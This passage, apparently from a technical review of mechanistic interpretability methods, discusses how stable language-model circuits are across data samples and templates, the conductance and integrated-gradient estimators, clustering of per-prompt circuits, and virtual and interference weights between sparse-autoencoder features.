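| Name task, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Name task, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
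| Verb agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Average over all models and tasks tested | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Resampling alone can thus change a large part of a circuit, although it did not change the circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. Méloux and colleagues do not report the effect of resampling alone for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, so it is unknown how much resampling contributed to the variation among the 330 circuits.

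New datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrap resamples, which is odd. If the datasets are the same size, both should vary about equally, because the mean of a resample scatters around the sample mean about as widely as the mean of a new sample scatters around the true mean. Méloux and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But on the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit error was 0.66 for bootstrap resamples and 0.15 for new datasets, which suggests that the two kinds of dataset also differed in some other way, perhaps in size. The bootstrap figures may therefore overstate how much circuits would change with a new sample.

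Other settings can affect the result more than the sample does. Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. On the greater-than task, a configuration that summed the scores gave the reference circuit, which had 28 edges. Another, which took the median and used a different kind of patching, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20, so this error gives little reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

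A low index can also come from a difference in size. A third configuration, with the sum and the second kind of patching, produced 16 edges and an index of 0.571. This is the value that results when all 16 edges belong to the 28-edge reference circuit (16/28), so the two circuits differ only in the reference circuit's 12 additional edges. A single edge also has a large effect when circuits are this small. Replacing one edge out of six lowers the index from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71.

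### Conductance and the noise in each score

Part of the instability comes from the error in each prompt's score, and a better estimator can reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose replacing integrated gradients with conductance. Both methods move the input from one prompt of a pair to the other in K steps. Let aₖ be an activation on the edge after k steps, and gₖ the gradient of the output metric with respect to that activation at the same point. The two scores are

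integrated gradients = ((a_K − a₀) / K) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1})

conductance = g₀ × (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ × (a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1} × (a_K − a_{K−1})

For edges that carry several activations, both methods add up the scores. Integrated gradients gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step, while conductance weights each gradient by how much the activation changed at that step. The two methods agree when the activation changes evenly, but it usually doesn't, because the network between the input and the edge is nonlinear.

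An invented example with two steps shows how this can reverse a ranking. The output is the sum of separate contributions from edges P and Q. P's activation rises to 4 in the first step and then stays there. Its contribution has a slope of 1 until the activation reaches 4, and a slope of 3 from that point on. Q's activation rises evenly to 6, and its contribution has a slope of 1 throughout.

| Edge | Activation at start, middle and end | Gradient at start and middle | Integrated gradients | Conductance | True effect of patching |
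|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 0, 3, 6 | 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Integrated gradients rank P first because they count the gradient of 3 in full, although the activation did not change while the gradient was 3. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, while integrated gradients can fail to. A transformer's residual stream is a sum of this kind, but later layers combine its terms nonlinearly, so the guarantee does not cover a whole model.

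To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from a dataset of roughly 10,000 for each task, and searched for a circuit in each subset. They report the mean and standard deviation of the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits at each circuit size. They did this separately for each template, because circuits also differ between templates. Across four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and three tasks, overlaps were overall higher with conductance than with integrated gradients, or at least equal. The conductance circuits were about as faithful as the others, so their added stability did not come from repeatedly selecting irrelevant edges.

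Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate scores and describe the older method as a noisy version of theirs. This is plausible, but the proof covers the order of edges on one pair of prompts, not the variation between samples. An error that is the same on every prompt adds no variation between samples, so conductance can reduce that variation only if the errors of integrated gradients differ from prompt to prompt. Even perfect scores would not remove the variation in the true effects, so C would still have a standard error of 1.0.

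### Averaging over paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make results less dependent on wording by avoiding paired prompts. They take 100 instances of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and average the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's parameters over the five. They then use singular value decomposition, separately for the attention heads and the MLP in each layer, to find the few directions that account for 95 percent of the squared size of these averaged gradients.

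A unit's importance is its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of parameters, multiplied by the consistency of its block (the attention heads or the MLP of one layer). Zhang and colleagues compute consistency by scaling each instance's gradient to length 1, averaging the results and taking the length of the average. The consistency is 1 if all instances push the parameters in the same direction and 0 if they cancel. No instance can dominate this factor, but like a signed mean, it is low for a block whose parameters are pushed in opposite directions by different inputs.

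On GPT-2 Small, the ranking did about as well as edge attribution patching or better, and it didn't need matched prompts. To test its stability, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15, with three random seeds for each number, and compared the ranking with the 26 attention heads in the circuit found by hand for the name task. Average precision, which is 1 when a ranking puts all 26 heads first, stayed between 0.65 and 0.68.

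This shows that the number of paraphrases hardly affects accuracy, but equally accurate circuits can still differ. With five paraphrases, about 16 of the top 26 heads were correct, so two such lists could share as few as 6 correct heads. The method also ranks only 168 large units (144 heads and 24 MLP matrices), so its stability is only weak evidence that selecting a few edges from tens of thousands would be stable.

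For the same number of prompts, adding new instances also reduces the error more than adding paraphrases of existing ones. Suppose scores have a variance of 1 between instances and a variance of 1 between wordings of the same instance. Then 100 instances with five wordings each give a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/500), or 0.11, while 500 instances with one wording each give √(2/500), or 0.06. Treating the first set as 500 independent inputs would understate its standard error by about 40%.

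### Why SCALAR's scores barely changed

Fillingham and colleagues report much more stable scores. They computed the scores for SCALAR from 576 sampled points in the training data and write that a second random sample gave "virtually identical scores". They give no figures, so it isn't clear whether the claim refers to individual edges or to the overall pattern.

Unlike the circuit studies, the remark concerns scores before any selection. Each pair of standard SAEs has 512 × 512, or 262,144, possible edges, and two sets of scores can look almost the same even when many edges near a cutoff change places. The benchmark is also less sensitive to such changes because its score combines results from 35 circuit sizes. If two edges with nearly equal scores swap places, this affects only the few circuits whose cutoff falls between them.

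How much the sample matters probably depends on the model too. Fillingham and colleagues ran their main tests on a toy model trained on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 Small, which is about 600 times as large as the Shakespeare model. But these models also differ in training data, and the circuits differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

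Squaring the scores before averaging can make the result either more or less sensitive to the sample. It helps with edges like B, whose signed mean of 0 has a standard error of 0.63, so even the sign is unknown. B's root mean square of 1.90 has a standard error of only about 0.39. When a source's non-zero scores all have the same size, taking the root also roughly halves the relative error, from 33 to about 17 percent for A. But squaring gives extra weight to unusually large scores, so the result depends more on whether the sample contains them.

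These advantages may not be enough to estimate individual edges accurately. In some of their experiments, Fillingham and colleagues use SAEs that keep 10 of 512 features active. If the SAEs here do the same and each sampled point is one token, the average feature is active at about 11 of the 576 points. The relative error of a root mean square would then be roughly 15 percent, and higher for rarer features. Computing the Jaccard index of the top 100 or 1,000 edges from the two samples would show whether the agreement extends to selected circuits.

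### Intervals, selection frequencies and held-out inputs

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. This cannot be the only test, because in their own results for verb agreement in Llama 3.2 1B, circuits from new datasets reached an average index of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77 percent of inputs.

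The index also treats all edges alike. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted version might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. Selection frequencies, the share of resamples in which each edge enters the circuit, show this directly. They should be reported with an interval for each edge's score, because edges can have a frequency near 50 percent for different reasons. A and C each enter the circuit in about half of the resamples, but A's interval is 0.4 to 1.6 and C's is 0 to 3.0. More data would narrow both intervals, though C would need far more than A to reach a given width.

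Neither measure requires many more runs of the model. If researchers save each input's scores, they can resample the saved numbers and repeat only the averaging and the selection. For 1,000 prompts and the edges of GPT-2 Small, that is about 32 million numbers. They should resample whole texts, or whole instances with all their paraphrases, because tokens from one text are not independent.

Selecting edges by their scores introduces a bias that resampling cannot correct. Edges whose scores happen to be too high in a sample are more likely to enter the circuit, so the scores of selected edges are too high on average. If all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small had a true mean score of zero and normally distributed errors, about 740 would still score more than two standard errors above zero.

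The remedy is to select edges on one part of the data and estimate their weights and intervals on another. On the held-out part, edges selected by chance would average about zero, while a real edge would on average keep its true score. The two parts should not share instances, because a chance edge could recur on a paraphrase of the same sentence. For an edge like C, the held-out part must also be large enough to contain the rare inputs on which the edge contributes, since a sample of ten inputs would include none of them a third of the time.

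## When an average combines different mechanisms

A larger sample makes an average more precise, but the average may still describe none of the inputs. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 of the ten-input example follow template X and inputs 6 and 7 follow template Y. Source B scores +3 on both X inputs and −3 on both Y inputs. If this pattern held over 10,000 inputs, half from each template, B's signed mean would be 0, with a standard error of 0.03 by the usual formula, even though B would score either +3 or −3 on every input.

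A mean of 0 would be a fairer summary if B's scores varied randomly around 0 within each template. Splitting the variance of the scores distinguishes the two cases:

variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

Each group counts in proportion to its number of inputs. With the other six inputs as a third group, the split is:

| Source | Mean on X | Mean on Y | Mean on the rest | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Share between groups |
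|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| B | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 100% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 0.67 | 7% |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | 2.13 | 0.43 | 17% |

All of B's variance lies between the groups. Most of C's lies within the third group, so knowing the group does little to predict C's score.

Some variance between groups arises by chance. Randomly assigning the ten inputs to groups of two, two and six would, on average, put 2/9 of the variance, or 22 percent, between groups for any source. A's 40 percent is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. B's 100 percent is stronger evidence, because only one in 630 random assignments would produce it. This comparison is valid only if the researcher defines the groups without looking at the scores.

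A difference between group means also does not prove that the connection differs. Source A has a mean score of 2 on template X and 0 on template Y because it does not fire on Y. If A acts through a fixed virtual weight, the connection is the same in both templates, and the difference comes from whatever activates A. Dividing each score by the source's activation separates the two possibilities. If source B has an activation of 1 on all four inputs, it adds 3 per unit of activation on X and subtracts 3 per unit on Y, so its effect per unit does change between templates.

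### The same model with a different edge weight

When groups have different means, the overall mean depends on how many inputs come from each. In a dataset with a share p of X inputs and the rest from Y, B's signed mean is

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

The average edge weight is −1.5 when a quarter of the inputs come from X, 0 when half do, and +1.5 when three quarters do. Two researchers studying the same model could therefore correctly report edge weights with opposite signs if their datasets contain different proportions of inputs from X.

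B's mean absolute score is 3 for every mix because it ignores the change of sign. Its conditional mean is +3 for every mix that includes X because it leaves out template Y, where the target is inactive. Its gated mean is 3p, which varies with the mix.

### Circuits that follow the template

Wu and colleagues looked for such groups in real models. They took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts written in different templates, scored the edges of GPT-2 Small by conductance, and selected a separate circuit for each prompt. They gave all the circuits the same target size, chosen so that the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. The circuits formed two clearly separated groups, each covering several templates, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between them.

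Comparing prompts by the full ranking of edge scores produced the same two groups, so the split does not depend on the cutoff used to define the circuits. Circuits also varied with the template on the name task and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M.

The split in verb agreement may be due to the position of the noun that determines the verb. After "The book from the shelves", the verb must agree with the first noun, so attention has to bring that noun's number forward from an earlier token. After "The authors said the book", the verb must agree with the last noun, which is already at the token where the model predicts the verb. The model could therefore use quite different edges for the two sentences, even though a person would apply the same grammar rule to both. The templates also differ in other ways, so this explanation would need a separate test.

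An intervention based on a circuit from one prompt can have the wrong effect on another. When Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encourages plural verbs on one sentence and patched it on a second, the model favoured singular verbs. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of templates.

*Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the circuits in models trained with mostly zero weights as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Wu and colleagues tested whether training models this way would solve the problem, using two coding tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

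The overlap between templates rose substantially as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between the two tasks also rose, to about the level found between templates of the quotation-mark task. The increase may therefore mean that a small set of neurons has to serve many purposes, rather than that the model has merged its circuits into one. Wu and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

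### One attention head with two kinds of input

A list of components can hide a difference between mechanisms, because the same component can respond to different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the name task at a finer level. Its method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends from one token to another. It splits the matrix that computes the head's attention into pairs of directions and measures how much each earlier component writes along each direction. It then removes the most influential of these signals until the attention falls below a threshold. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for one prompt.

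Franco and colleagues balanced their prompts across two name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits separated cleanly by whether the recipient of the object was named first or second in the opening pair, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. The grouping of inputs therefore depends on the model, and a researcher cannot determine it from the prompts alone.

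One head in GPT-2 Small copies the correct name to the output. It was active whether that name came first or second, but the combined signals it received in the two orders pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative). When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a parallel pair. When it came first, that cue was unavailable, and the head relied on more general signs of sentence structure. A single edge weight into this head would combine the two cases, even if the weight were the same size in both.

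A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals after reading examples of each one, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. By their statistical criterion, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable. The grouping of circuits does not depend on the descriptions.

### A good circuit made from two tasks

The usual test of a circuit may not reveal that it combines mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks. One pair was addition and entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. They averaged edge scores from integrated gradients over the examples, kept the top 5 percent of edges in Llama-3.1 8B, and tested the resulting circuit on each task separately.

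| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture performs at least as well as both. Of its edges, 28 percent belong to both single-task circuits, 15 percent only to the addition circuit, 55 percent only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent to neither. The mixture circuit is therefore mostly a union of the other two, and its high faithfulness is not evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

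Averaging over a mixture of tasks can lower an edge's score without necessarily removing it from the top of the ranking. An edge that scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 0.4 in an even mixture, which may still be enough for selection. If only 2 percent of the examples were additions, the average would be 0.016, and the edge would probably drop out. An average over several mechanisms can therefore lose the rare ones while keeping the common ones, as Rai and colleagues also warn.

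### Words that start with E

The same problem occurs with features. In one test, Gemma 2B read a few words with their first letters and then had to give the first letter of another word. The correct answer was always E. Each SAE feature in layer 5 was scored by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the difference between the logit for E and the average logit for the other letters. When these scores were averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had scores about ten times larger than the rest.

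A small circuit based on these averages would keep the two features that matter most overall and discard the rest. But on about 20 percent of the prompts, such as one with the token "Env", a different feature had the highest score, so the circuit would leave out the largest contributor.

The features that took over were not close variants of the main two. Only 6 percent had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.025 to either one, compared with nearly a quarter of all features. They may be backups that act when the main features do not, or they may result from feature absorption, in which a feature for a particular word replaces the general feature for its first letter. The test covered one task and one SAE, so the 20 percent is not an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere.

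### Different circuits that work alike

Circuits that share few edges may still implement the same computation, so low overlap does not by itself show that different inputs use different mechanisms. In an extreme example from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), two subgraphs of the same model share only 4.1 percent of their combined edges, yet both perform the name task perfectly.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A model reads five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The task was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control sample of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

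The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. Edges found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, so the circuits were less specialized by frequency than a comparison of their edges alone suggested. In the four models larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands confirmed that they were interchangeable.

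Makou and colleagues attribute the structural differences to redundancy. Suppose that edges R and S carry the same signal and that either one is enough. A pruning algorithm that tests R first will remove it, because S still carries the signal, and must then keep S. If it tests S first, it keeps R. The two circuits have no edges in common, but the model works the same way. Even repeated extractions within one frequency band gave different circuits.

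A control experiment supports their method. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Their tests detected differences in both structure and function, so the negative result for word frequency is not due to a general inability to detect separate mechanisms. However, the tests could miss differences in accuracy below 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and did not cover specialization by token position or by feature.

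This weakens the case for separate mechanisms where low overlap is the only evidence, but it doesn't refute the template results. Differences in word frequency don't change the structure of the copying task, whereas a new order of names can remove a cue the model relied on. Wu and colleagues also found their two groups in the ranking of all edge scores, before selecting any edges, so the order of pruning cannot have caused the groups.

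The most direct evidence comes from testing a circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. For each pair, they tested whether each variant's circuit explained the other variant about as well as the other variant's own circuit did, allowing for sampling noise.

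| Result | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The two circuits are fully interchangeable in about a third of the pairs, and it is rare for neither to transfer. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one variant may use everything the other uses and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Faithfulness can drop sharply when a circuit is tested on another variant. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. The Jaccard index, which measures overlap between circuits, hardly distinguishes the three outcomes, so it is a poor substitute for testing transfer.

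Such tests should keep only the selected edges, because extra edges can make circuits look interchangeable when they are not. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Averaging edge weights is still a problem when features are redundant. If feature R carries the signal in one template and feature S carries it in another, their averages will make both look like moderate contributors everywhere. Neither average gives the contribution on either template, whether one calls this two mechanisms or one mechanism with two routes.

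### Overlap at different levels of detail

Whether inputs appear to share a mechanism also depends on the size of the units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit contained the top 10 percent of units. They formed a task circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits, and measured what share of an example's circuit it covered.

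Median coverage for scores from integrated gradients was 88.6 percent when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9 percent when they were single neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE features were only slightly more consistent than those made of neurons.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits were specific to their tasks. They measured how much a task's accuracy fell when they removed its own circuit, and subtracted the average fall when they removed other tasks' circuits. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons. The component circuits were consistent largely because they contained the same MLPs for every task, so the high figure for components is weak evidence of a single mechanism for each task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six task circuits were MLPs.

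Low coverage among neurons and features can occur even when the model uses a single mechanism. For example, two addition problems with different numbers may activate different features at the same step of the same procedure. A researcher could then group these features into one family and add up their contributions before comparing inputs.

The scoring method also affects which components a circuit includes. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total contribution from layer to layer. Component circuits found for the same task by integrated gradients and by relevance patching had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits found for different tasks by integrated gradients alone had an index of 0.56. Comparisons between groups of inputs should therefore use the same method and units.

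### Reporting one edge weight per group

If the templates are known, the simplest remedy is to calculate each edge weight separately for each template, with its standard error and number of inputs. If the weights differ by much more than their standard errors, the report should list them separately, as +3 on X and −3 on Y for B. Readers can then compute the signed mean for any mix of inputs. For example, if 80 percent of inputs come from X and 20 percent from Y, the mean is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. For a target-weighted mean, readers also need each template's average target activation, because that average determines how much the template counts.

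Templates with similar weights can be grouped so that each estimate uses more inputs. The grouping should be based on all the edges of interest, since two templates may have similar weights on one edge but not on another.

Ordinary text has no template labels, so researchers have to look for groups in the scores. Rai and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. For each input, list the scores of all edges as one long vector.
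2. Mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total absolute score, and replace the scores with 1 for marked edges and 0 for the others.
3. Compress these vectors to 20 numbers each with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs differ most.
4. Group the inputs with k-means, an algorithm that places each input in the group with the nearest average.
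5. Average the scores and select a circuit within each group.

The number of groups can come from the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the inputs cluster with how tightly unstructured data would.

The ten-input example shows why the second step helps. K-means with two groups, applied to the original scores, would put input 8 in a group by itself because C's score of 10 outweighs every other difference. With ones and zeros, a large score counts no more than a small one.

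However, this step also drops the signs. A and B are both marked on input 1, and only B is marked on input 6, so the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with −0.83 for the original signed scores. Scaling each signed vector to length 1 would prevent large scores from dominating while preserving the difference in B's sign.

Rai and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of tasks, and every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the method divided a mixture of name-task and sequence-completion examples (continuing a repeated pattern) into seven clusters, four for names and three for sequences. Within single tasks, it also separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, although two of the 13 variants involved were spread over several clusters.

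They then tested the clusters' circuits on different examples and compared them with circuits from random groups. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. Among pairs where at least one circuit transferred, the clusters were not consistently more distinct than random groups. So clustering can suggest where strong differences lie, but researchers still have to confirm them on held-out inputs and against random splits.

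For each group that passes these checks, a useful report gives the edge weight, the variance within the group, and the group's share of the dataset. Franco and colleagues add a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. Unlike an average, this is a circuit the method found on a prompt.

### When to stop splitting

Splitting a group never increases the variance within groups, and that variance reaches zero when each input has its own group, so a lower variance is not enough to justify another split. Rai and colleagues found that even the gap statistic produced too many groups within single tasks, so they set the number of groups to the number of known variants. This is not possible for unlabelled text.

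Smaller groups also give less precise averages. Suppose that N inputs fall into K groups of equal size and that the goal is to predict the score on a new input from a known group. Using separate group means instead of the overall mean reduces the expected squared error if

true variance of the group means > variance within groups × (K − 1)/N

With 1,000 inputs and a variance of 1 within groups, two groups are worthwhile if the variance between them exceeds 0.001. For 50 groups the threshold is 0.049, and for 500 groups of two inputs each it is about 0.5. The true between-group variance is unknown, and chance differences inflate the observed value, so it is safer to choose the number of groups, K, by how well the group means predict scores on held-out inputs.

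*Query Circuits* introduces a separate circuit for each input to explain why the model gave a particular answer to that prompt. But a circuit fitted to one prompt doesn't show how the model handles other prompts, and some of its edges may reflect noise or an arbitrary choice between redundant routes.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. The model's behaviour would then determine the groups, but the claim that each task has one circuit could become true by definition. If circuits differ slightly on every input, the definition could produce as many tasks as inputs. It needs a limit on how much two circuits can differ and still count as the same, ideally based on whether each circuit works on the other's inputs.

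Groups are also more useful if a researcher can recognise them without rerunning the analysis. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new inputs to their clusters. If the assignment requires an input's contribution scores, a researcher cannot use the group's edge weight to predict those scores in advance. If groups are instead defined by the order of two names or the position of a noun, a researcher can identify the group from the text and choose the right edge weight before measuring anything.

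## Whether one edge weight can describe all inputs

When the text shows which group an input belongs to, a researcher can choose an edge weight before measuring anything. No groups are needed for the direct path between two transcoder features, because the score on any input is the source feature's activation times a fixed virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues consider this clean separation between what depends on the input and what does not the main strength of transcoders for circuit analysis.

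If every connection worked this way, V would fully describe each one, and averages of scores would describe only how often and how strongly the model uses that connection on a particular dataset.

### What the virtual weight leaves out

Two features can also influence each other through attention heads and through features between them. Attention and the gradients through an ordinary MLP vary from text to text, and the target's threshold can cancel a contribution entirely. Indirect paths cause a further problem even if every virtual weight is constant.

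Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target. It also drives an intermediate feature, which has an activation of ReLU(a − 2) and a virtual weight of −1 to the target.

| Source's activation | Direct contribution | Contribution through the intermediate feature | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The total effect changes sign as the source becomes more active. V correctly gives the direct contribution in each row, but a researcher who patches the source and lets the intermediate feature respond will measure the total effect, shown in the last column. To check V by patching, the researcher has to hold every intermediate feature fixed.

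### How often the map between two features is linear

An ordinary MLP between two SAE features has no virtual weight, but its effect could still be close to linear. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often this is the case. They train one TopK SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then study the function that turns the first SAE's activations into the second's. The Jacobian is the table of this function's gradients, one for each source and target. With t for the target's activation, the training loss is

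loss = error of the first SAE + error of the second SAE + (λ/k²) × sum of |∂t/∂a| over all pairs

Here k is the number of features each SAE keeps active per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most gradients towards zero, so that each target depends strongly on only a few sources.

To test linearity, Farnik and colleagues started from activations observed on real text. They varied one source's activation from zero to 5 or more, kept the other sources fixed, and recorded one target. Of 10,000 such curves, 88 percent were linear. Another 10 percent had the shape of a JumpReLU, flat on one side of a jump and linear on the other, and 2 percent had neither shape.

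In a second test, they lowered a source's activation by 1, a large change given the median activation of 2.5. For 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs in Pythia-410M, the target changed by almost exactly as much as the gradient predicted. In most of the failures, the curve had a jump, the source started close to it, and the reduction took the target to zero.

This is good evidence that a gradient predicts the effect of a large intervention on the same input. But it doesn't show that the gradient is the same on other inputs, because each curve holds the rest of the context fixed. The toy MLP from the first section would pass the test perfectly. As the source activation rises from 0 to 5, the target follows a straight line in all three contexts, but the slope is +3 in one, −3 in another and 0 in the third.

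The figures also cover only pairs in which both features are active, and only SAEs trained with a penalty that makes the maps more linear than they are with ordinary SAEs. Many of the straight lines may also be nearly flat, since the penalty favours small gradients. To find out whether one number is enough, researchers would need to measure the slope for the same pair in many contexts and compare its spread with its mean.

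### Why unused connections can have large weights

V is constant on the direct path, but a large V does not show that the model uses the connection, because the limited width of the residual stream can also produce large weights. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has to carry three sources, each to its own target. The most even arrangement places the three directions 120 degrees apart. Each source then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own target and −0.5 to the other two.

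If only the first source fires, the weights of −0.5 don't matter, because the other two targets would be inactive anyway. If the first two sources fire together, each with an activation of 1, the negative weights do harm, because the targets of those sources each receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. The task requires none of these six negative weights, which exist because three features have to share two dimensions.

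Larger dictionaries make this worse. The dot product of two random directions in a 256-dimensional stream typically has a magnitude of about 0.06. But the largest accidental weight to a given target would be about 0.23 among 4,096 random sources, and about 0.3 among ten million. A real connection with a weight of 0.2 could therefore rank below accidental ones.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such accidental weights in small networks whose ideal weights were known. The first network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them, so the ideal weight was 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive in both, but the accidental weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

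In a second network, 128 features passed through 16 dimensions and the ideal weights formed a more complicated pattern. Real and accidental weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues consider this case closer to what happens in language models.

Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight, and the second depends on whether removing the weight raises the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the first definition counts −0.2 as interference, while the second counts the whole 0.8 as real if removing it raises the loss. The first definition requires knowing the ideal weights, which nobody knows for a trained language model.

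Measuring the loss for every weight takes too much compute in large models, so Olah and colleagues compared it with scores that are faster to compute: the size of the weight, its average contribution, a target-weighted version of that average, and how often the connection is used. These scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total loss effect they recovered than by how many real weights they found. This suggests that the real weights they miss are mostly unimportant. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

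According to the same note, a major reason for studying one prompt at a time was to avoid interference. An attribution graph cannot contain a connection between features that never fire together, but such connections are still part of the network. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these connections help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. A weight that is irrelevant on ordinary text may therefore matter on an unusual input.

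### Restricting the features to one domain

One remedy from 2025 leaves the virtual weights unchanged but considers only features that are active in a narrow domain. The test case was addition, using the 10,000 prompts "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. In the 18-layer model with the game-naming feature, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. They form about 8.6 million ordered pairs, compared with about 10¹⁴ for a transcoder with ten million features.

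Within this domain, most of the connections made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to "lookup" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That lookup feature connects to features for sums ending in 5, which also receive input from a lookup feature for 7 plus 8. The virtual weights thus gave a more general version of the circuit found on the single prompt "36+59".

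Addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can run every prompt in the domain and plot when each feature fires. Restricting the domain also does not remove all interference. Two features may each be active on some addition problems but never on the same one, so the virtual weight between them is still unused. Discarding pairs that are never active together would remove these cases, but it would also remove perfect inhibitors, as happens with TWERA.

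### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

The most thorough test of virtual weights in a trained language model is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Turner and colleagues chose a transformer small enough to examine every direct connection. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a context length of 1,024 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It does not rescale the stream, so each path is a fixed product of matrices.

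They replaced the MLP with the transcoder described earlier and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The sources include 5,120 tokens and positions, and the model has four attention heads.

| Connection | Number of combinations | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
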